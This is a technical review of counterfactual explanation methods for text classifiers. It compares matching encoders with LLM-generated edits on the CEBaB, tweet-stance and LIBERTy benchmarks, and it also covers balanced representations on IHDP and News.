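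A classifier may also react to rewording itself. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) tested the language model DeepSeek-R1 on 919 medical exam questions about patients. Swapping the patient's gender changed 14.9% of its answers, but paraphrasing a single sentence changed 14.1%, so the first figure is poor evidence that the model's answers depend on gender. Yang and colleagues recommend comparing every targeted edit with a paraphrase that changes about as many words. *CEBaB* has no edits that only paraphrase, so part of each reference effect may be a reaction to new wording. This probably matters little for food, where the effects are large, and more for noise.

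### Three ways to measure the error

The classifiers output a probability for each star rating, so an effect is a list of five changes in probability. If $y^h$ is the effect measured with the human edit and $y^m$ is the estimate, the three measures are

$$\mathrm{L2} = \|y^h - y^m\|, \qquad \mathrm{Cos} = 1 - \frac{y^h \cdot y^m}{\|y^h\|\,\|y^m\|}, \qquad \mathrm{ND} = \big|\,\|y^h\| - \|y^m\|\,\big|$$

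where $\|y\|$ is the length of the list, meaning the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Cosine distance compares only the directions of the two effects, and the norm difference (ND) compares only their sizes. L2 distance depends on both.

Suppose a friendlier waiter changes the probabilities of one to five stars by −0.1, −0.3, 0, +0.1 and +0.3. Three wrong estimates would score as follows.

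| Estimate | L2 | Cosine | Norm difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right direction, half the size | 0.22 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Opposite direction, right size | 0.89 | 2 | 0 |
| No effect | 0.45 | undefined | 0.45 |

The second row shows why the norm difference is misleading by itself. L2 is the distance between the classifier's predictions for the human edit and the match, because both effects subtract the prediction for the original review, which cancels.

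Gat and colleagues report the plain average of the three measures as their headline error. Lower is better, but the average has no natural unit, so it is mainly useful for ranking methods.

### Results with one match

The explained classifiers were DistilBERT, BERT and RoBERTa, trained on *CEBaB* reviews, and the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, which rated the reviews without such training. These models are several generations old, as is the version of ChatGPT that generated the counterfactuals, so the results are best read as a 2023 comparison. The causal encoder in the table is the one Gat and colleagues trained with the six comparisons.

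| Method | Error with one match or generated text | Error with ten |
|---|---|---|
| Propensity score | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| Random candidate | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Encoder trained to predict the star rating | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Off-the-shelf encoders | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Exact matching on predicted concepts | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Causal encoder | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| ChatGPT, instructions only | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| ChatGPT with examples | 0.30 | 0.28 |
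| Fine-tuned T5 | 0.28 | 0.24 |

The causal encoder was the best matching method for all five classifiers. Its lead over random matching was modest, partly because every candidate has the new value of the concept, so even a random good-service review usually moves the prediction in the right direction.

Propensity matching did worse than random matching. It is better suited to estimating average effects than individual ones, since two reviews can have the same propensity score but little else in common. Text adds another problem because the predictor gives a review that describes a rude waiter a very low probability of good service, so its closest match among the good-service reviews is the one whose service sounds least good.

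The encoder trained to predict star ratings fails because it places reviews with the same overall rating close together, so it tends to match a three-star review to another three-star review. This hides the effect of service, as matching on stars did in the restaurant example in the first section. The encoder's average cosine distance was 0.73, compared with 0.60 for random matching, so it was worse than chance at finding the direction of an effect.

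Abraham and colleagues introduced exact matching on predicted concepts in 2022 as a simple baseline, and it outperformed most of the established explanation methods they tested. One exception was the S-Learner, which fits a regression of the classifier's predictions on the concept labels and uses it to predict the effect of changing a label. It had a lower L2 error than exact matching for all four models that Abraham and colleagues trained to predict five-star ratings, including BERT (0.74 against 0.81). Gat and colleagues nevertheless left the established methods out of their tests on the grounds that exact matching had outperformed them all. The causal encoder would probably have beaten the S-Learner too, since its L2 error for BERT was 0.70 with one match and 0.63 with ten.

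In the same 2022 results, TCAV's estimates for BERT were so small that its L2 error, 0.82, is close to what a method would get by always predicting no effect. Random matching did worse than that, at 0.96, and exact matching was no better. The causal encoder's error of 0.70 is an improvement, but it is still far from explaining individual predictions accurately. Its advantage is larger on the norm difference, where it scored 0.39 and always predicting no effect would score about 0.8.

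### Why generated texts did better

Even with instructions alone, ChatGPT had a much lower error than any matching method. Some of this advantage may come from the benchmark's use of human edits as references. Generators that had been given more human edits ranked higher. T5 was trained on the edits in *CEBaB*'s training set, ChatGPT with examples was given twelve, and ChatGPT with instructions alone was given none.

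*LIBERTy* criticizes this kind of test more strongly, arguing that it measures how well a model imitates human editing. Both people and language models change as few words as they can, so their edited texts resemble each other whether or not a real change in service would have produced such a review. In *LIBERTy*'s own test, which uses a known causal model, the ranking reversed and matching outperformed generation.

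Imitation probably doesn't explain the whole gap on *CEBaB*. The benchmark's graph has no mediators, so the right counterfactual leaves the food, ambiance and noise unchanged. A light edit does this and also preserves the writer's style and the review's length, which another diner's review can't do. But this graph is unusually favourable to editing. If slow service also made the food arrive cold, an edit that changed only the service would miss part of the total effect.

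### What ten matches add

Averaging over ten matches lowered the headline error of every method. Even ten random candidates (0.54) did almost as well as the single best match from the causal encoder (0.52), and ten exact matches (0.49) did better.

Part of this gain comes from averaging itself, because the distance from a point to the average of several others is never more than its average distance to them. L2 is the distance between two predictions, so averaging ten random candidates can't increase its expected value, even if none of them is a good match. For the causal encoder, averaging reduced L2 from 0.65 to 0.57 and cosine distance from 0.52 to 0.43. The norm difference hardly changed (0.37 in both cases), and for BERT and RoBERTa it rose slightly.

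When a method ranks its candidates, later matches are worse, which works against this gain. Gat and colleagues plotted the L2 error for DistilBERT using only the first match, then only the second, and so on. The causal encoder's first match had the lowest error, and the error rose steadily with rank, so similarity in the learned space indicates which candidates are better.

Error rises with match rank, which explains why the Top-K curve reaches its minimum near K = 20 and returns to the single-match error near K = 100. The curve covers only changes with more than 250 candidates, so 100 matches can be up to 40% of those available. If every candidate were included, all the matching methods would give the same estimate because ranking would no longer matter. After its minimum, the causal encoder's curve rises more steeply than the others because its early matches were better and its error started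 lower.

An analyst shouldn't adopt K = 20 as a general rule. A change with only 60 suitable candidates would probably need a smaller K. Finding the best K also required human edits for comparison, which an analyst explaining a new classifier wouldn't have.

### Adding the true edits to the candidates

Gat and colleagues repeated the test with the human-written counterfactuals added to the candidates. The causal encoder's error with one match fell from 0.52 to 0.09. Choosing the correct counterfactual gives zero error, because the match and the reference are the same text. If the encoder's wrong choices had an average error of 0.52, as its matches did before, it chose the correct counterfactual about five times in six.

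The encoder was the same in both tests, so the large difference suggests that the candidate set is the bottleneck. For many test reviews, no other diner's review in the set describes a similar meal with the right change in service. But the encoder may still not pick the best of the ordinary candidates. Choosing between two other diners' reviews is harder than recognising a true edit, which often shares most of its words with the original. Gat and colleagues could have separated the two problems by reporting the error of the best ordinary candidate for each review, the lowest error a perfect encoder could reach.

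They suggest enriching the candidate set as future work. Generating a counterfactual for each new review would bring back the work that matching is meant to avoid. It might take less work to generate reviews for rare combinations of concepts, such as good service with terrible food, because each could serve as a match for many reviews.

### Which parts of the training matter

Gat and colleagues retrained the encoder with parts of the method removed, and tested each version on three candidate sets. One held only the ordinary reviews, another added the true edits, and the last added misspecified edits, in which ChatGPT had changed the wrong concept. The table shows the three measures averaged over all five classifiers, with one match.

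| Training | Ordinary candidates | With true edits | With misspecified edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.52 | 0.09 | 0.58 |
| Concept labels from ChatGPT | 0.51 | 0.09 | 0.56 |
| No filtering of ChatGPT's edits | 0.52 | 0.08 | 0.64 |
| Without counterfactuals | 0.53 | 0.19 | 0.57 |
| Without valid matches | 0.51 | 0.06 | 0.69 |
| Without misspecified counterfactuals | 0.52 | 0.04 | 0.70 |
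| Without invalid matches | 0.52 | 0.11 | 0.58 |
| Real reviews only, no generated edits | 0.52 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Generated edits only, no real matches | 0.53 | 0.14 | 0.62 |

On the ordinary candidates, every version scored between 0.51 and 0.53, and Gat and colleagues describe the differences as insignificant. All of them beat the off-the-shelf encoders (0.59), so the training clearly helps, but this test can't show which part is responsible. Either real reviews sorted by their labels or ChatGPT's edits were enough on their own to produce the gain.

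The versions differ on the other two candidate sets. An encoder that never trained on misspecified counterfactuals had the lowest error when true edits were present (0.04) and the highest when misspecified edits were present (0.70), because it had learned to favour any near-copy of the original. An encoder trained on misspecified counterfactuals but no good ones tended to reject near-copies in general, and its error with the true edits present doubled to 0.19.

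Gat and colleagues conclude that only the full method performs consistently well on both of these sets, but the margins are small. Leaving out all of ChatGPT's edits raised the error by about 0.01 with the true edits present and 0.02 with the misspecified ones. Leaving out the invalid matches made a similarly small difference. More importantly, neither set resembles normal use, because an ordinary candidate set contains no edited copies of the review to be explained. The closest real case might be a collection of form letters or product reviews with many near-duplicates.

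For someone rebuilding the method, these results suggest starting with real texts alone, since that didn't increase the error on the ordinary candidates. ChatGPT's labels worked as well as the human ones, which is encouraging because a new dataset is unlikely to come with five annotators per text. But restaurant reviews are easy to label automatically, and ChatGPT's labels may not work as well for the symptoms in a patient's message.

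### A second benchmark, with GPT-4 as the editor

Gat and colleagues built another benchmark from tweets about abortion, atheism, climate change, feminism and Hillary Clinton. The classifiers predict a tweet's stance on its subject (support, oppose or neutral). The concepts to change are the writer's age (teenage or elderly), gender, and job (farmer or professor), each of which can be unknown.

The tweets didn't come with these concepts, so Gat and colleagues added them. They left 30% of the 4,000 tweets as they were and had GPT-4 rewrite the rest as if a particular kind of person had written them. They chose the profiles so that the concepts would correlate with stance. Among tweets assigned to elderly writers, 70% originally opposed their subject, compared with 19% of those assigned to teenagers. GPT-4 then wrote six reference counterfactuals for each of the 500 test tweets.

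The DistilBERT classifier was trained on the original stance labels, and the RoBERTa classifier on new labels that GPT-4 assigned after rewriting the tweets. GPT-4 labelled 65% of the tweets neutral, compared with 26% in the original data, which weakened the correlations and left only small effects to explain in the RoBERTa classifier.

Each tweet's candidate matches were all about other subjects, so a tweet about feminism might be matched to one about climate change. The errors below are averages over both classifiers and all three measures.

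| Method | One match or generated text | Ten |
|---|---|---|
| Random candidate | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Propensity score | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Off-the-shelf encoders | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Exact matching on predicted concepts | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Causal encoder | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| ChatGPT, instructions only | 0.41 | 0.38 |

(The averages in the paper pool the two columns, giving 0.59 for the causal encoder, 0.66 for random matching and 0.39 for ChatGPT. The printed average for exact matching is also 0.66, but the individual figures give 0.62.)

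The ranking resembles the one on *CEBaB*, but the causal encoder's lead is smaller. With ten matches, it is only 0.02 ahead of exact matching and 0.06 ahead of random matching. The choice of candidates made the test unusually hard. A tweet's subject is one of the four concepts in the graph and belongs to the adjustment set, but no candidate has the same subject as the tweet it is matched to, so none is a valid match under the method's definition. The subject is a real confounder in these data, because 37% of the climate tweets have a teenage writer but only 18% of the abortion tweets do. The test therefore measures how well each method chooses among close but invalid matches, which differs from the task the encoder was trained for.

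ChatGPT's lead is harder to interpret here than on *CEBaB* because its prompt was nearly the same as the one used to generate the references with GPT-4, which also had to return a stance label. Two models from the same company, given nearly the same instructions, are likely to make similar edits, such as adding "OMG" whenever the writer is meant to be a teenager.

A language model may also change more than the prompt requests. *RATE* (2024), a method for explaining the models that score chatbot responses, compares a rewritten text with a rewrite of that rewrite, so that changes caused by the rewriting tend to cancel. The stance benchmark does something similar by accident for the 70% of tweets that GPT-4 had already rewritten, because both the tweet and its counterfactual are in GPT-4's style. For the other 30%, the reference effect also includes the difference between a human-written tweet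 and GPT-4's version of it.

### Averages, rankings and stronger confounding

Both benchmarks score estimates of individual effects. Abraham and colleagues state that they don't evaluate estimates of the average effect (CaCE), and Gat and colleagues follow them. This puts matching at a disadvantage, because matching estimates average effects more accurately than individual ones. Order-faithfulness also went untested, although Gat and colleagues proved a theorem about it. An error of 0.52 doesn't determine how often a method correctly ranks food above service.

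Neither benchmark varies the strength of confounding. The correlation between food and service in the restaurant reviews comes from what the reviewers wrote, and Gat and colleagues chose the correlation in the tweets. *MCCE* (2024), which studies explanations when some concepts are unrecorded, comes closest to varying confounding on *CEBaB*. It hides each of the four concepts in turn from the explanation methods, making that concept an unmeasured confounder, but it doesn't change the correlations between concepts.

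A researcher could test this directly on *CEBaB* by removing reviews from the training and candidate sets until the food and service labels agreed in 60%, then 80%, then 95% of the remaining reviews, while keeping the set sizes constant across steps. The human edits in the test set would still supply the references. Matching should get worse at each step because reviews with good service and bad food become scarce. ChatGPT with instructions alone uses neither set, so its error should stay the same as long as the classifier being explained doesn't change.

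## Tests against texts generated from a known causal model

The edited reviews in *CEBaB* only approximate the true counterfactuals. *LIBERTy* avoids this problem by generating both the texts and their counterfactuals from causal models written for the benchmark. It came out in January 2026, and two of its four developers, Nitay Calderon and Roi Reichart, had also worked on the causal encoder. Matching beats generation on *LIBERTy*, which reverses one of the earlier findings.

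### From equations to texts

A structural causal model has an equation for each variable, which computes its value from the variables that influence it and a random noise term. One of the three datasets consists of interviews with nurses, and the equation for a nurse's department is

$$D = \mathrm{round}(0.5\,G + 0.4\,R + 0.4 + \varepsilon_D)$$

Here $G$ is gender (0 for female, 1 for male), $R$ is race, coded as a number from 0 to 3, and $\varepsilon_D$ is normally distributed noise. Results below 0 count as 0 and those above 3 count as 3. The four possible values stand for family practice, intensive care, psychiatry and emergency.

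James, a nurse in one of the paper's examples, is an African American man ($G = 1$, $R = 0$) who works in psychiatry. If his noise term is 0.8, the equation gives 0.5 + 0 + 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.7, which rounds to 2, or psychiatry. To find the counterfactual in which the nurse is a woman, the researchers keep the noise at 0.8 and set $G$ to 0. This gives 1.2, which rounds to 1, or intensive care. Gender also affects the equations for licence and seniority, but here those values stay the same after rounding.

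GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, then turns the values into a text, using a persona and a template. The persona supplies personal details, such as learning Spanish after turning 40, and the template supplies a structure, such as a series of interview questions. Both stay the same for the counterfactual. GPT-4o isn't given the equations. It runs at temperature zero, so it always picks the most likely next token. Random sampling could make the original and counterfactual texts quite different, and the researchers couldn't hold that randomness fixed.

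### Three datasets and five models

Each causal model has eight or nine variables. One is the label that the explained models predict, and the others are the concepts whose effects an explanation should estimate.

| Dataset | Text | Label | Concepts | Test pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace violence | Interview with a nurse | No violence, verbal, physical | Gender, age, race, years of experience, licence, department, seniority | 1,317 |
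| Disease detection | Post on a medical forum | Migraine, sinusitis, influenza | Dizziness, light sensitivity, facial pain, weakness, fever, congestion, headache | 932 |
| CV screening | Personal statement | Not recommended, potential hire, recommended | Gender, race, age, education, socioeconomic status, work experience, volunteering, certificates | 998 |

The texts average 310 to 350 words. In two of the datasets, the concepts influence the label. In the disease posts, the disease causes the symptoms, so it confounds the effect of each symptom on a model's prediction.

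Of the explained models, DeBERTa, T5 and Qwen 2.5 (1.5 billion parameters) learned the task from 1,500 generated texts, while Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and GPT-4o worked from a prompt alone. Some of the models predict poorly, and Qwen got only 49% of the CV labels right. The test is still valid because an explanation should describe what a model does whether or not the model is correct.

### Incidental changes in the references

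Thirteen annotators checked samples of the texts. They found that 94% of the concept values were stated or implied, though only 85% in the CVs, and rated the counterfactuals 4.4 out of 5 for plausibility.

But the paired texts also differ in ways that the equations don't specify. James trained as a registered nurse before becoming a licensed practical nurse, while his female counterpart trained as a practical nurse from the start. In one pair of CVs, raising the applicant's socioeconomic status from low to medium also added a claim about leading teams, which a hiring model might well reward. These are correct counterfactuals under the benchmark's definition because GPT-4o is part of the causal model. The reference effects therefore include how the explained model responds to new wording and invented details.

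Llama's predictions for the nurses suggest that this reaction can be large. For each of the seven concepts, the absolute changes in its three probabilities added up to between 0.21 and 0.23 on average. If Llama were responding mainly to the concepts, some would probably matter more than others, so these similar figures look more like the effect of rewriting the interview. Generating a second version of each text with all the concepts unchanged, like the paraphrases that Yang and colleagues recommend, would show how much of the effect comes from rewriting. With effects this similar, it is unsurprising that no method did much better than chance at ranking them for Llama in this dataset.

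### Errors and rankings

The researchers compared several kinds of explanation. For generation, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro edits the original text. The matching methods average over the three closest candidates and differ only in how they measure similarity:

- The outcome-trained encoder is a DeBERTa model trained to predict the label, and the matcher compares its representations of the texts.
- Concept vectors list the predicted probability of every value of every concept.
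- Exact matching requires the same predicted values for all the other concepts, with one mismatch allowed if no perfect match exists.
- Two off-the-shelf encoders, one for sentence embeddings and one an untrained DeBERTa, had no training on these datasets.

Linear erasure removes the information about a concept that a linear classifier could extract from the explained model's internal representation, then measures how the model's prediction changes.

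The error is the same average of three distances that Gat and colleagues used. The scores aren't directly comparable with those on *CEBaB*, because the models and the number of classes differ.

| Method | Error | Order-faithfulness | Error, violence | Error, disease | Error, CVs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-trained encoder | 0.34 | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Concept vectors | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
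| Exact predicted concepts | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| Sentence embeddings | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Untrained DeBERTa | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Generation | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Linear erasure | 0.65 | 0.46 | – | 0.65 | – |

The researchers applied linear erasure only to the disease posts and the three trained models. On the same tests, generation had an error of 0.59 and the outcome-trained encoder 0.29, so erasure still had the highest error.

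Order-faithfulness here measures how often a method correctly ranks the effects of two changes to the same text, class by class. Suppose changing an applicant's education shifts the three class probabilities by (−0.3, +0.1, +0.2), and changing gender shifts them by (−0.1, 0, +0.1). Subtracting the gender shifts from the education shifts gives (−0.2, +0.1, +0.1). If a method's estimates differ by (−0.1, −0.05, +0.15), two of the three signs match, so the score is 0.67.

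Random guessing would score about 0.5, so generation's average of 0.49 looks no better than chance. On the disease posts, generation scored 0.10 for Llama, probably because of ties. If neither edit changes the model's output, the two estimated effects are identical and their difference is zero, which matches neither a positive nor a negative sign. Matching averages over three matches, which produces fewer ties and gives it some advantage on this measure.

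The researchers also ranked whole concepts by the size of their average effects. The outcome-trained encoder put 85% of concept pairs in the right order, followed by concept vectors (82%), exact matching (77%), sentence embeddings (73%) and generation (61%). Each ranking involves only 21 or 28 pairs, so the gap between the top two methods is less than one pair per test. The rankings don't directly test the order-faithfulness theorem, because they use absolute effect sizes and the theorem concerns signed effects.

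### Why generation lost its lead

*LIBERTy* attributes the earlier success of generated counterfactuals to the human-edited references in *CEBaB*, because a language model scores well against them by editing as a person would. When the reference comes from the causal model's equations, a plausible edit can still be wrong.

The new benchmark may favour matching in a similar way, which is a difficulty for this explanation. GPT-4o wrote the original texts, the reference counterfactuals and the matching candidates, using the same prompts and the same kinds of personas and templates, whereas the generation method depends on Gemini's edits. A classifier trained on GPT-4o's texts may react to the way Gemini phrases a master's degree as well as to the degree itself. Part of matching's advantage is legitimate, because real candidates usually do come from the same source as the texts to be explained.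 To measure the rest, the researchers could have GPT-4o make the edits, or have another model write the candidates.

The reversal is also less uniform than it appears from the averages. Without the disease posts, generation and sentence embeddings both have an error of about 0.50, and the concept-based matchers' error is only 0.06 lower. For GPT-4o's predictions on CVs, generation has the lowest error, 0.43 against 0.50 for the outcome-trained encoder. Even so, the results differ greatly from those on *CEBaB*, where generation had a much lower error than every matcher.

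The poor results on disease posts don't fit the idea that generation fails because the model lacks the equations. Only light sensitivity and congestion influence another symptom (headache). For each of the other five symptoms, a correct counterfactual changes only that symptom, so editing the text should work well.

A possible cause is how the texts express the absence of a symptom. GPT-4o receives a list that omits absent symptoms, so its posts usually don't mention them. An editor asked to remove weakness might instead write "I don't feel weak", and a classifier that has rarely seen a symptom denied could mistake this for a sign of weakness. Reading a sample of the edits would show whether this happened.

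The choice of prompt made a smaller difference. The researchers compared four prompts on the CVs with the three trained models. They chose the one that fixes the confounders and names the mediators, and describe it as the best. However, their table lists an error of 0.57 for that prompt and 0.54 for another. Even the lower error is above those of the outcome-trained encoder (0.28) and concept vectors (0.42) on the same tests, though it is close to that of sentence embeddings (0.52).

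The best prompt is called "Fix All", but its printed wording lists all the concepts and allows changes to those linked to the target. The prompt that told Gemini to leave everything else unchanged had the highest error, 0.59. This supports the researchers' view that minimal edits miss part of the effect, although the differences between the prompts are small.

Two other differences may have hurt generation. The matchers averaged over three texts, while the paper describes only one generated text per change. Averaging ten generated texts lowered ChatGPT's error on *CEBaB* by only about 0.03, so the first difference can't explain much. The texts are also far longer than restaurant reviews, so an edit can miss something in more places. Gemini 1.5 Pro is an old model, and a newer one might handle long texts better.

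### Matching on every other concept also fixes the mediators

In the CV equations, gender and race affect an applicant's quality only through education and the variables that education influences. The equation for education is

$$E = \mathrm{round}(0.4\,(R + A + G) + \varepsilon_E)$$

where $A$ is the age group, and the values 0 to 3 run from high school to a doctorate. Changing gender from female to male adds 0.4 before rounding, which raises education by one level for about 40% of applicants.

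Suppose a hiring model ignores gender but adds 0.10 to the probability of "recommended" for each level of education. The average total effect of changing gender is then 0.04. A matcher that holds every other concept equal compares a woman with a bachelor's degree to a man with a bachelor's degree and finds no effect. This is the correct direct effect, but the benchmark's references contain the total effect.

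The problem affects 13 of the 22 concepts across the three datasets, because each influences at least one other concept in the text. It applies directly to exact matching and concept vectors. Sentence embeddings probably have the same problem to some degree, since similar CVs tend to describe similar education. Yet both concept-based matchers scored better than every other method except the outcome-trained encoder.

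One reason is that this mistake barely worsens scores for individual effects. In the hiring example, an estimate of zero is exactly right for the 60% of applicants whose education wouldn't change. Matching only on race and age instead gives the right average effect, but each match has their own level of education, which may be far from the level the original applicant would have had. The table compares root-mean-square errors, assuming the noise in the education equation has a standard deviation of 0.5.

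| Method | Estimated average effect | Typical individual error |
|---|---|---|
| Education held equal | 0 | 0.063 |
| Education free to vary, one match | 0.04 | 0.082 |
| Education free to vary, three matches | 0.04 | 0.067 |
| Education free to vary, very many matches | 0.04 | 0.058 |

With three matches, as in the benchmark, the wrong adjustment set has a slightly lower individual error than the right one. The last row also shows that the error can't reach zero in this example, because the reference depends on the applicant's own noise term and the CV contains only the rounded result. No method that uses only the texts can close the whole gap to zero, though the researchers treat that gap as room for improvement.

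The mistake should show more clearly in average effects, and the rankings of whole concepts are consistent with this. Two of the seven symptoms influence another concept, compared with five of the seven concepts for nurses and six of the eight for CVs. Exact matching ranked 84% of pairs correctly for symptoms, 78% for nurses and 69% for CVs, while concept vectors ranked 88%, 83% and 75% correctly. This is only suggestive, because the datasets also differ in other ways. Separate error figures for gender and race in the CVs would be a better test.

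### A space trained on the outcome

The outcome-trained encoder has a different weakness, because its representation may contain part of the treatment's own effect. Suppose a model's prediction is $aT + bC$, where $T$ is the treatment and $C$ is a confounder, and suppose the representation contains only this number. For a text with $T = 0$ and $C = c$, the closest candidate with $T = 1$ has a confounder value $c'$ that satisfies

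$$a + bc' = bc, \qquad \text{so} \qquad c' = c - \frac{a}{b}$$

The matched texts then have the same prediction, so the estimated effect is zero, although the true effect is $a$. If a certificate and each additional level of education both add 0.10 to an applicant's score, the encoder matches an applicant with a master's degree and no certificate to one with a bachelor's degree and a certificate. This is the same mistake as matching restaurant reviews on their star ratings.

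A real representation contains more than one number. Suppose it also records the confounder separately, with weight $\lambda$, so its coordinates are $aT + bC$ and $\lambda C$. If the match's confounder differs by $\delta$, the squared distance is

$$(a + b\delta)^2 + \lambda^2\delta^2$$

This is smallest at $\delta = -ab/(b^2 + \lambda^2)$, and the estimated effect becomes

$$a + b\delta = a\,\frac{\lambda^2}{b^2 + \lambda^2}$$

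With $\lambda = b$ the matcher recovers half of the true effect, and with $\lambda = 3b$ it recovers 90%. A separate coordinate for the treatment would not change these results, because all candidates have the same treatment value. The bias therefore depends on how strongly the encoder separates the confounders from the prediction.

On *CEBaB*, Gat and colleagues found that an encoder trained on star ratings did no better than random matching, as this argument would predict. But matching with an outcome-trained encoder was the best method on the new benchmark, and estimates near zero can't explain its scores. For DeBERTa's predictions about nurses, its error was 0.11, while a method that always predicted no effect would have an error of at least about 0.25, even if its undefined cosine distance were counted as perfect.

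The researchers suggest that training on the label gives the encoder representations suited to the task. In terms of the formula, training may have given more weight to each concept that matters for the label, and less to hobbies and family anecdotes, without merging the concepts into a single score. It is unclear why this didn't happen on *CEBaB*. Food and service both move a review along one scale from bad to good, so one can easily offset the other, but the labels for CVs and workplace violence are ordered in much the same way. The two tests also used different encoders, which could be the cause.

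The encoder's advantage depends heavily on which model it explains. The table shows errors averaged over the three datasets.

| Explained model | Outcome-trained encoder | Concept vectors | Sentence embeddings | Generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| T5 | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.59 |
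| GPT-4o | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.58 |

The error is lowest for DeBERTa, which has the same architecture as the encoder and learned to predict the same labels. The two models are likely to rely on the same concepts and even the same phrases. T5 and Qwen also learned from these labels, and the encoder still has a clear lead for both. Llama and GPT-4o did not, and the encoder's lead over sentence embeddings shrinks to 0.01 for Llama and 0.05 for GPT-4o. Results for a large commercial model explained from its outputs alone will probably be closer to the last row than the first.

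Training the encoder only on texts with the same treatment value would remove the treatment's effect from the training signal, much as fitting a prognostic score only to untreated outcomes does. This would require a separate encoder for each concept and leave fewer texts to train it on. An easier precaution is to compare the other concepts within each matched pair. If candidates with a certificate consistently have less education than their matches, the certificate is offsetting the lower education in the encoder's representation.

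The researchers left the causal encoder out of these tests, describing learned causal representations as outside their scope, so nobody knows whether it would outperform generation here. In principle it could avoid both weaknesses, because an analyst can leave mediators out of its adjustment set, and its training places texts with different treatment values close together when they agree on the confounders. However, part of that training uses counterfactuals written by a language model, and such texts were poor substitutes for the references on this benchmark. An encoder trained only on real matches would also be worth testing, especially since it and the full version performed almost equally well on restaurant reviews.

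## Balanced representations tested on partly simulated data

Training the causal encoder for texts requires a list of concepts to hold equal. A hospital may record hundreds of characteristics per patient but have no such list. Researchers who study patients and customers have therefore developed another way to build a matching space. They train a representation that gives the treatment and control groups similar distributions but still predicts outcomes. Most of their tests combine real covariates with simulated outcomes, so they know the true effects.

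### Balance as a training objective

A model of treatment effects learns from patients under the treatments they received, but has to predict outcomes for the same patients under treatments they didn't receive. If almost no men took drug A, the model has little evidence about how men respond to it. Johansson, Shalit and Sontag (2016), in *Learning Representations for Counterfactual Inference*, address this by training a representation $\Phi$ together with a predictor $h$. They minimise

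$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\left|h(\Phi(x_i),t_i)-y_i\right| + \alpha\,\mathrm{disc}(\hat P^{F}_\Phi,\hat P^{CF}_\Phi) + \frac{\gamma}{n}\sum_{i}\left|h(\Phi(x_i),1-t_i)-y_{j(i)}\right|$$

The first term is the prediction error on the observed outcomes. The second penalizes imbalance, where $\hat P^{F}_\Phi$ pairs each patient's representation with the actual treatment and $\hat P^{CF}_\Phi$ pairs it with the opposite one. The last term penalizes the difference between patient $i$'s predicted counterfactual and the outcome of $j(i)$, the patient in the other group who is nearest to $i$ on the original covariates. The weights $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ set how much each penalty counts.

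Johansson and colleagues left out the nearest-neighbour term because it didn't improve their neural networks' results. The networks therefore predict the missing outcome instead of taking it from a match, but an analyst could also match in the same representation.

They measure imbalance with the discrepancy distance:

$$\mathrm{disc}(P,Q)=\max_{\beta,\beta'}\left|E_P\big[(\beta-\beta')^2\big]-E_Q\big[(\beta-\beta')^2\big]\right|$$

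Here $\beta$ and $\beta'$ are any two predictors from a chosen class, such as linear functions. The discrepancy is large if two predictors nearly agree on the observed data but disagree strongly once we swap the treatments. In that case, we can't tell from the observed data which one to trust.

For linear predictors and equally large groups, the discrepancy is half the distance between the groups' average representations. The penalty then only pulls the averages together, and groups with the same average can still be very different. One might contain only moderately ill patients, and the other a mixture of healthy and critically ill ones. (With unequal groups, the formula multiplies each average by its group's share of the sample, so equal averages don't generally minimise it.)

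Much of the later work uses distances that compare whole distributions. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares the averages of many nonlinear functions of the representation between the two groups. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance we would have to move the points of one group to reproduce the other.

Johansson and colleagues also prove a bound on how much worse a linear predictor can be when trained on the observed outcomes instead of the missing ones. The version an analyst can minimise includes the average distance, in the original covariates, from each patient to the nearest patient in the other group. Changing the representation doesn't reduce that distance, so poor overlap remains a problem.

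### IHDP and News

The Infant Health and Development Program (IHDP) was a randomized experiment on whether child care and home visits improve the later test scores of premature infants. The statistician Jennifer Hill turned it into a benchmark in 2011 by removing every treated child with a non-white mother, which made the groups differ. The benchmark has 139 treated children, 608 controls and 25 covariates. A formula generates both potential outcomes from the covariates, so there is no hidden confounder.

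Johansson and colleagues built the News benchmark from 5,000 *New York Times* articles, which they represent as counts of 3,477 words. The treatment is reading an article on a phone instead of a desktop computer, and the outcome is the reader's opinion of it. A topic model summarises each article as a list $z$ of 50 topic weights. The simulated opinion is

$$y = 50\,(z\cdot z_0 + t\, z\cdot z_1) + \varepsilon$$

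where $z_0$ and $z_1$ are typical topic mixtures for desktop and phone, $t$ is 1 for phone, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. The phone's effect is therefore $50\, z\cdot z_1$. The probability that someone reads the article on a phone is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\kappa(z\cdot z_1 - z\cdot z_0)}}$$

At $\kappa = 0$, the device is chosen at random. At the usual setting of 10, an article has a 95% chance of being read on a phone if its similarity to the phone mixture is 0.3 higher than its similarity to the desktop mixture.

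In the table, the individual error is the root-mean-square error of the estimated individual effects, and the average error is the absolute error of the estimated average effect. BART is a regression model that adds up the predictions of many small decision trees.

| Method | IHDP, individual | IHDP, average | News, individual | News, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 5.8 | 0.7 | 3.3 | 0.2 |
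| BART | 1.7 | 0.2 | 3.2 | 0.2 |
| Network without balancing | 1.9 | 0.5 | 3.8 | 1.1 |
| Balanced network | 1.6 | 0.3 | 2.0 | 0.3 |

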